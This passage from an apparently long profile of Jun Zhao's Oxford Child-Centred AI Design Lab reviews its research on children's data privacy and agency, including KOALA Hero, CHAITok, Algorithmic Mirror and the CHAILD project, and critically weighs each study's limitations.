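Only about 1.2% of the developers who received the email answered the survey, and those who cared about children's privacy were probably more likely to reply. The 85% figure may therefore not be representative of the industry as a whole. The confusion over libraries is easier to believe, since less conscientious developers are unlikely to understand them better. *Developers Say the Darnedest Things* (2022), a separate team's study based on 127 surveys and 27 interviews, supports this finding. It reports that most developers of children's apps did not fully understand the libraries they used and relied on app stores to spot privacy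 problems.

### KOALA Hero

Zhao's group also built KOALA Hero, an Android app that shows families the trackers in the apps they already use. Parental control apps mostly let parents monitor or restrict what a child does, and offer little help with datafication, the conversion of a person's activity into data that companies collect, analyse and use to make inferences.

*KOALA Hero* (Zhao, Duron and Wang, 2022) describes three workshops in which five families with children aged 6 to 10 tried a first prototype. The prototype listed the child's most used apps, with expert reviews and the companies that might receive data from each app. Two families found the tracking information very useful. The other three thought it was only good to know, and one parent said dealing with tracking was a job for institutions. Families wanted to act on what they saw, for example by stopping data from going to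 a certain company. Four of the five parents did not want children to manage the risks themselves.

The researchers responded by adding buttons to block trackers and a video that explained the trackers as "cookie monsters". By the time of *KOALA Hero Toolkit* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), the monsters had become elves and the app was part of a larger kit. EWADA's *Exploring the KOALA Hero Toolkit* (2024) places this work in the Oxford Martin Programme on Ethical Web and Data Architectures.

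The app sorts the trackers in each app into essential, advertising, social and other, and shows on a map where the data go. It uses TrackerControl, an existing Android tool, to monitor network traffic as well as search each app's code, so it can detect data leaving the phone, which the 2018 study could not do. The kit also includes 18 printed cards, each describing a kind of data that an app might collect ("You are friends with Sarah and Tom on Snapchat"), and a task sheet that takes families through three of the child's apps.

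In May and June 2023, 17 families with 23 children aged 10 to 14 came to the lab for a session of about 90 minutes. They first filled in a survey. Fifteen of the 17 parents wanted to discuss data collection with their children, but only three felt confident about doing so. Eight children and nine parents knew that other companies might use data from an app. Each family then worked through the task sheet for about 40 minutes and talked about what they found.

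The number of trackers shocked nearly all of them. One family found 21 in the music game Magic Tiles. A parent asked why an educational app had an Amazon tracker that it classed as essential. Children began to work out what companies could infer by combining data, and one 11-year-old suggested that someone's friends list, language and browsing history might reveal their ethnicity.

Families also made decisions together, and the children often led because they knew the apps. In one family, a 10-year-old did not want to block anything in Piano Tiles because it was "such fun", and a 12-year-old sibling proposed blocking only the social trackers. Some families blocked all but essential trackers, while others made an exception for an app they valued.

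Wang and colleagues report that families moved from understanding trackers, to relating them to their own lives, to questioning the power of large companies. They had designed the kit around a theory that describes the same three kinds of thinking, and the task sheet led families from the tracker information to the cards and then to the blocking controls. The progression may therefore reflect the order of the tasks as much as any change in how families think.

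The families were also unusually well educated; 12 of the 17 parents had a master's degree or PhD. The study had no comparison group that only talked about privacy for the same length of time, and the researchers used the surveys to prompt discussion rather than to measure learning. They encouraged families to take the kit home, but the results cover only the single session and don't show whether anyone kept the trackers blocked.

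Parents and children also asked for help from outside the home. They wanted schools to check the privacy of the software they use and to teach about data as well as the danger of strangers, and they wanted laws that work. One 12-year-old doubted that the GDPR was protecting anyone's data, given how many trackers the app had found on the phone of a child under 13.

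## Leading the Oxford Child-Centred AI Design Lab

Zhao founded the lab in the Department of Computer Science, with support from the Human Centred Computing group. The lab, which calls itself OxfordCCAI, was active under its own name by June 2022, when it sent the British government evidence on the Online Safety Bill.

The lab does research and design work, and also aims to help regulators write child-specific rules for AI, according to Zhao's research page, *Research Age-Appropriate AI for Children at Oxford University*. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding body, funds CHAILD, a study of children's agency. Ethical Design, a programme for people who make products for children, has support from the government agency Innovate UK and from a university fund for putting research to use. The Oxford Martin School funds EWADA, the programme on data architectures.

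### From trackers to algorithms

Zhao's app research was mostly about where children's data went. The lab also studies what companies do with the data, such as guessing a child's age and interests and choosing the next video to match. Ge Wang, then Zhao's doctoral student, was first author of the main studies. One, from 2022, involved 48 children aged 7 to 13. According to *Agency in Child–AI Interaction* (Voysey, Vizgirda and colleagues, 2026), it showed that gaps in the children's knowledge of who processes their data kept them from making informed choices. A 2023 co-design study on coping with datafication, with 53 children aged 7 to 14, won a best paper award at CHI.

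The team turned to AI systems in general with *Informing Age-Appropriate AI*, a CHI 2022 paper on the principles and practice of AI for children. Zhao writes in *Designing for children's autonomy and agency in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) that such reviews found that designers of AI systems supporting children's learning, health and safety often overlooked data privacy and safeguarding, and rarely considered children's agency. The reviews also found that general policies on AI ethics contained little about children.

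Wang, Zhao, Van Kleek and Shadbolt took up that second gap in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024, in *Challenges and opportunities in translating ethical AI principles into practice for children*. They identified four problems:

- The principles take little account of child development, although children's needs vary with age, background and character.
- They pay little attention to parents, and tend to assume that parents know more than their children, which is often untrue of digital technology.
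- Developers usually evaluate safety with numerical measures, which are poor at capturing a child's long-term wellbeing.
- Different disciplines and industries do not coordinate their work on principles for children.

The University of Oxford's *AI ethics are ignoring children, say Oxford researchers* reports that the researchers wanted parents, developers and children to have more say, and designers to get more direct help putting principles into practice. They also called for child-centred legal and professional accountability, and for more collaboration between fields such as design, algorithms and data protection law. The article is a perspective piece, so the researchers argue for these measures without testing them. Most of the measures depend on goodwill, since only legal accountability would bind an unwilling company.

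### CHAITok

The lab's best-known prototype is CHAITok, an Android app with a TikTok-style feed of short videos. Recommendations on an ordinary feed depend on data that viewers can't easily see or change, but in CHAITok children could adjust how the app used their data and immediately see different recommendations.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested it with 109 children aged 10 to 13 in England, each in one session, and presented the results at CHI in 2024. About one in three described their usual experience of social media algorithms as passive, and one said that as TikTok collects more data, "you just become a zombie". Voysey and colleagues report that children felt more empowered when they could change the settings and see the effect.

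The researchers defined "data autonomy" as people's ability to understand, control and reflect on the collection and processing of their data and the inferences drawn from them. In the children's comments, they looked for a *sense* of data autonomy, such as feeling in control or having a say, which they distinguished from data autonomy itself. The distinction matters outside the study because a settings page can make a child feel in charge while changing very little. A company that earns money from viewing time might have a reason to build such a page, though CHAITok's designers did not.

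### A map of what teenagers have watched

CHAITok was a controlled environment and did not use the children's own social media histories. Kondo, Dunnell and colleagues (2026) write in *Interactive visualizations for adolescents to understand and challenge algorithmic profiling* that lessons from such environments can be hard to apply in real life. Their tool, Algorithmic Mirror, therefore shows teenagers a map of videos they have watched. Yui Kondo and Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute worked on it with Zhao's lab, the MIT Media Lab and Carnegie Mellon University. Zhao is eighth of the nine authors.

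The tool works in five steps:

1. The teenager requests a viewing history from YouTube, TikTok or Netflix and uploads the file.
2. Software adds missing information. TikTok supplies only web addresses and times, for example, so the software looks up each video's caption.
3. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrites all the descriptions as short summaries in a similar style.
4. A second model turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that videos on similar subjects have similar numbers. An algorithm called UMAP uses these to place the videos on a flat map.
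5. The tool labels the most common topics and adds a slider, which shows how the map changed over the years.

The rewriting in step 3 stopped videos from clustering by platform, as they had in early versions. TikTok captions, full of hashtags and emoji, had looked more like each other than like Netflix summaries on the same subject.

Zhao said in the Oxford profile that nearly a hundred teenagers from Europe, Australia, North America and Japan had uploaded their data, and that the volume kept breaking the server. The published results, which appear from the method and dates to come from the same study, cover 27 participants aged 12 to 16. They took part between July and September 2025, and 16 of them lived in Japan. Together they uploaded records of nearly 750,000 viewings, some from when they were four or five years old.

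In sessions of about an hour, the teenagers explored their maps and talked about what they saw. Almost all said they had become more aware of how much data platforms collect. One 14-year-old was puzzled by a cluster labelled "writing assistance", then realised that YouTube's history probably included adverts for Grammarly, a writing tool. A 15-year-old who had watched videos about performance pressure in K-pop pointed out that an algorithm might wrongly conclude that the viewer was nervous about performing. Some wanted to delete their history or keep their platforms separate. Others liked accurate recommendations and were happy for platforms to share data.

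Kondo and colleagues conclude that teenagers want control over their data largely because they care how others see them. The interviews support this, but the map is the researchers' reconstruction, and the platforms' real profiles may look quite different. This matters most for data sharing between companies. The researchers report that the tool helped participants recognise profiling across platforms, and one 14-year-old thought it was "cool" that rival companies shared this data. But the tool had combined the histories, so the map is no evidence that YouTube, TikTok and Netflix exchange them. Only nine participants had uploaded data from more than one platform. The study did not check whether the teenagers later changed any settings or habits.

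### CHAILD and the meaning of agency

Both prototypes are designed to give children more agency, and the CHAILD project ("Children's Agency in the Age of AI") aims to work out what that means. It runs from 1 February 2025 to 31 January 2027 and receives part of the funding from a £32.4 million UKRI scheme for interdisciplinary research.

Zhao's research page lists CHAILD among the projects she leads. Formally, Shadbolt is the principal investigator, and the University of Oxford's *New research advancing children's digital autonomy receives UKRI funding* names Zhao as co-investigator. OxfordCCAI's *CHAILD* calls her a co-lead, along with the philosopher Carina Prunkl and the learning scientists Manolis Mavrikis, Wayne Holmes and Kaśka Porayska-Pomsta of University College London. Another co-lead is Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords whose 5Rights Foundation campaigns for children's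 rights online.

The project aims to develop a practical way to evaluate children's agency, along with guidelines for designers and recommendations for policymakers. The team began with a literature review. In August 2025 Voysey and colleagues, including Zhao, searched the ACM Digital Library, a large collection of computing research, for work on "agency", "autonomy" and "empowerment", because researchers often use these terms interchangeably. They found 152 publications and kept the 25 that reported studies with children, involved AI and dealt with children's agency in using it.

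Sixteen of the 25 papers defined none of these terms, including two of the four that came from the lab's own series on datafication.

To infer what the other researchers meant, the team looked at the four words on either side of each term. Some wrote of "preserving" agency or children "losing" it, as if children already have it and technology threatens it. Others wrote of "fostering" or "developing" it, as if it grows with help. These assumptions can lead to different designs. A designer who wants to preserve agency might remove a manipulative feature, while one who wants to develop it might add guidance and gradually withdraw it.

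Children in the studies showed agency in several ways. Preschoolers planned which videos to watch and what to do afterwards, then followed their plans. A child coding with an AI assistant compared it to a teammate but added, "I'm the captain". Agency is harder to recognise when a child agrees with an AI than when the child refuses. When one child copied out an AI-generated story and saw no reason to change it, the researchers could not tell whether the child had made a choice or gone along with the AI. A measure that counted only resistance would miss children who had thought about a suggestion and liked it.

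CHAILD had not settled on a measure by January 2026, almost halfway through the project. In the talk *How can AI support children's agency?*, Dias Duran (2026), the project's full-time philosopher, presented the choice of metrics as an open question to the audience. By then the team had launched a study of children's use of generative AI and, according to OxfordCCAI's *The Year of 2025* (2026), was working on benchmarks for child-centred AI. In April 2026 CHAILD researchers led a workshop at CHI on how children make decisions with other people, following workshops on child-centred AI in 2023 and 2024.

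### What designers make of it

The Ethical Design programme began in 2025 to bring this research to companies. Zhao works on it with Boyin Yang and FamStudio, an industry partner. In its first year, it ran a workshop for 20 industry designers.

In *Exploring a Design Framework for Children's Agency through Participatory Design*, Yang and Zhao (2026) studied how designers reason about children's agency when using a framework. Participants in their workshop were committed to ethical AI for children, but often struggled to see why agency matters or how to build for it. The framework helped them spell out trade-offs they had previously judged from experience. It is less clear whether this leads to better products, since the study examined the designers' reasoning and not how children used what they made.

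The lab has turned its approach into *The CHAI Design by Agency toolkit*, in which designers first decide which kinds of agency they value, for whom and why. They then match these to parts of the product, redesign the functions that matter most, and review how their thinking has changed. They rate a child's involvement as low, medium or high, but according to the toolkit, higher is not always better. A four-year-old may be better off with a video app that simply stops than with one that offers ten settings.

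### Protection, agency and public policy

Zhao's main public argument is that protecting children from AI is necessary but not enough. Her 2026 article describes four kinds of risk: unfair decisions, harmful content, loss of privacy, and emotional attachment to AI systems. She argues that in each case children have little power to question what happens or get help. Designers who only restrict children may prevent them from learning to manage risks, while those who assume children are fully capable may overlook how vulnerable they are.

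OxfordCCAI's 2025 interview *Dr. Zhao discusses agency by design with industrial leaders* compares this with road safety, where adults teach children to cross roads step by step instead of forbidding it. The comparison works well for skills such as checking a source or refusing a request for personal information. It works less well for recommendation algorithms because, unlike traffic, they adapt to each child to keep their attention.

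Zhao herself makes a similar point about algorithms in *Child-centered AI researcher reveals critical need for a multisectoral approach* (Evans, 2024). She told Evans that debate before Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 had centred on harmful content and dangerous strangers. Her research suggested that many worries about screen time and content were partly about manipulation by systems that keep children watching and may show them increasingly harmful material. She welcomed the final act's provisions on algorithms but said that platforms kept changing their tactics. She added that children of three or four cannot yet resist this kind of nudging.

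That makes her strongest claim harder to accept. In the 2026 article, Zhao calls agency the foundation of all other ethical principles for children's AI, because a child cannot demand fairness from a system they cannot question, or benefit from an explanation they cannot interpret. This is a good reason to give older children more agency. But a regulator can ban the profiling of toddlers whether or not they understand it, so at least some protection does not depend on the child's agency. The University of Oxford acknowledges on its *CHAILD* page that meaningful decisions may be difficult for children under five.

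Part of Zhao's answer is that agency need not mean acting alone. Drawing on the psychologist Albert Bandura, she also counts it as agency when a child relies on someone with more power or knowledge, such as a parent, or when people act together. For teenagers, she suggests replacing counts of "likes" with responses such as "I relate", so that friends can support each other without competing for approval. She presents this as a direction for future work and has not tested it.

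She has also worked on standards and policy. She belonged to the working group for IEEE 2089, a 2021 engineering standard for age-appropriate digital services, and to an expert group on online safety data at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body. In 2025 she contributed to the Children's AI Design Code and spoke at a United Nations event for the 35th anniversary of the Convention on the Rights of the Child. The lab has advised the OECD on measuring children's digital wellbeing.

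In the Oxford profile, Zhao recounts a colleague's more basic objection that "agency" is a Western idea and may not translate across cultures. She replied that this is why research teams need people from different backgrounds, to make their work as inclusive as possible. A diverse team is more likely to notice the problem, but her reply doesn't settle whether agency should remain the central aim where families place more weight on obedience or shared decisions. Her broader definition of agency helps somewhat, because it includes decisions children make with and through others.

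The evidence so far can't settle the matter. Fifteen of the 25 studies in the CHAILD review took place in the United States, and all 25 treated agency as a good thing. Kondo and colleagues saw no clear differences between countries, but they could easily have missed some, because only 11 of their 27 teenage participants lived outside Japan. All 27 had also volunteered for a study about controlling their own data.
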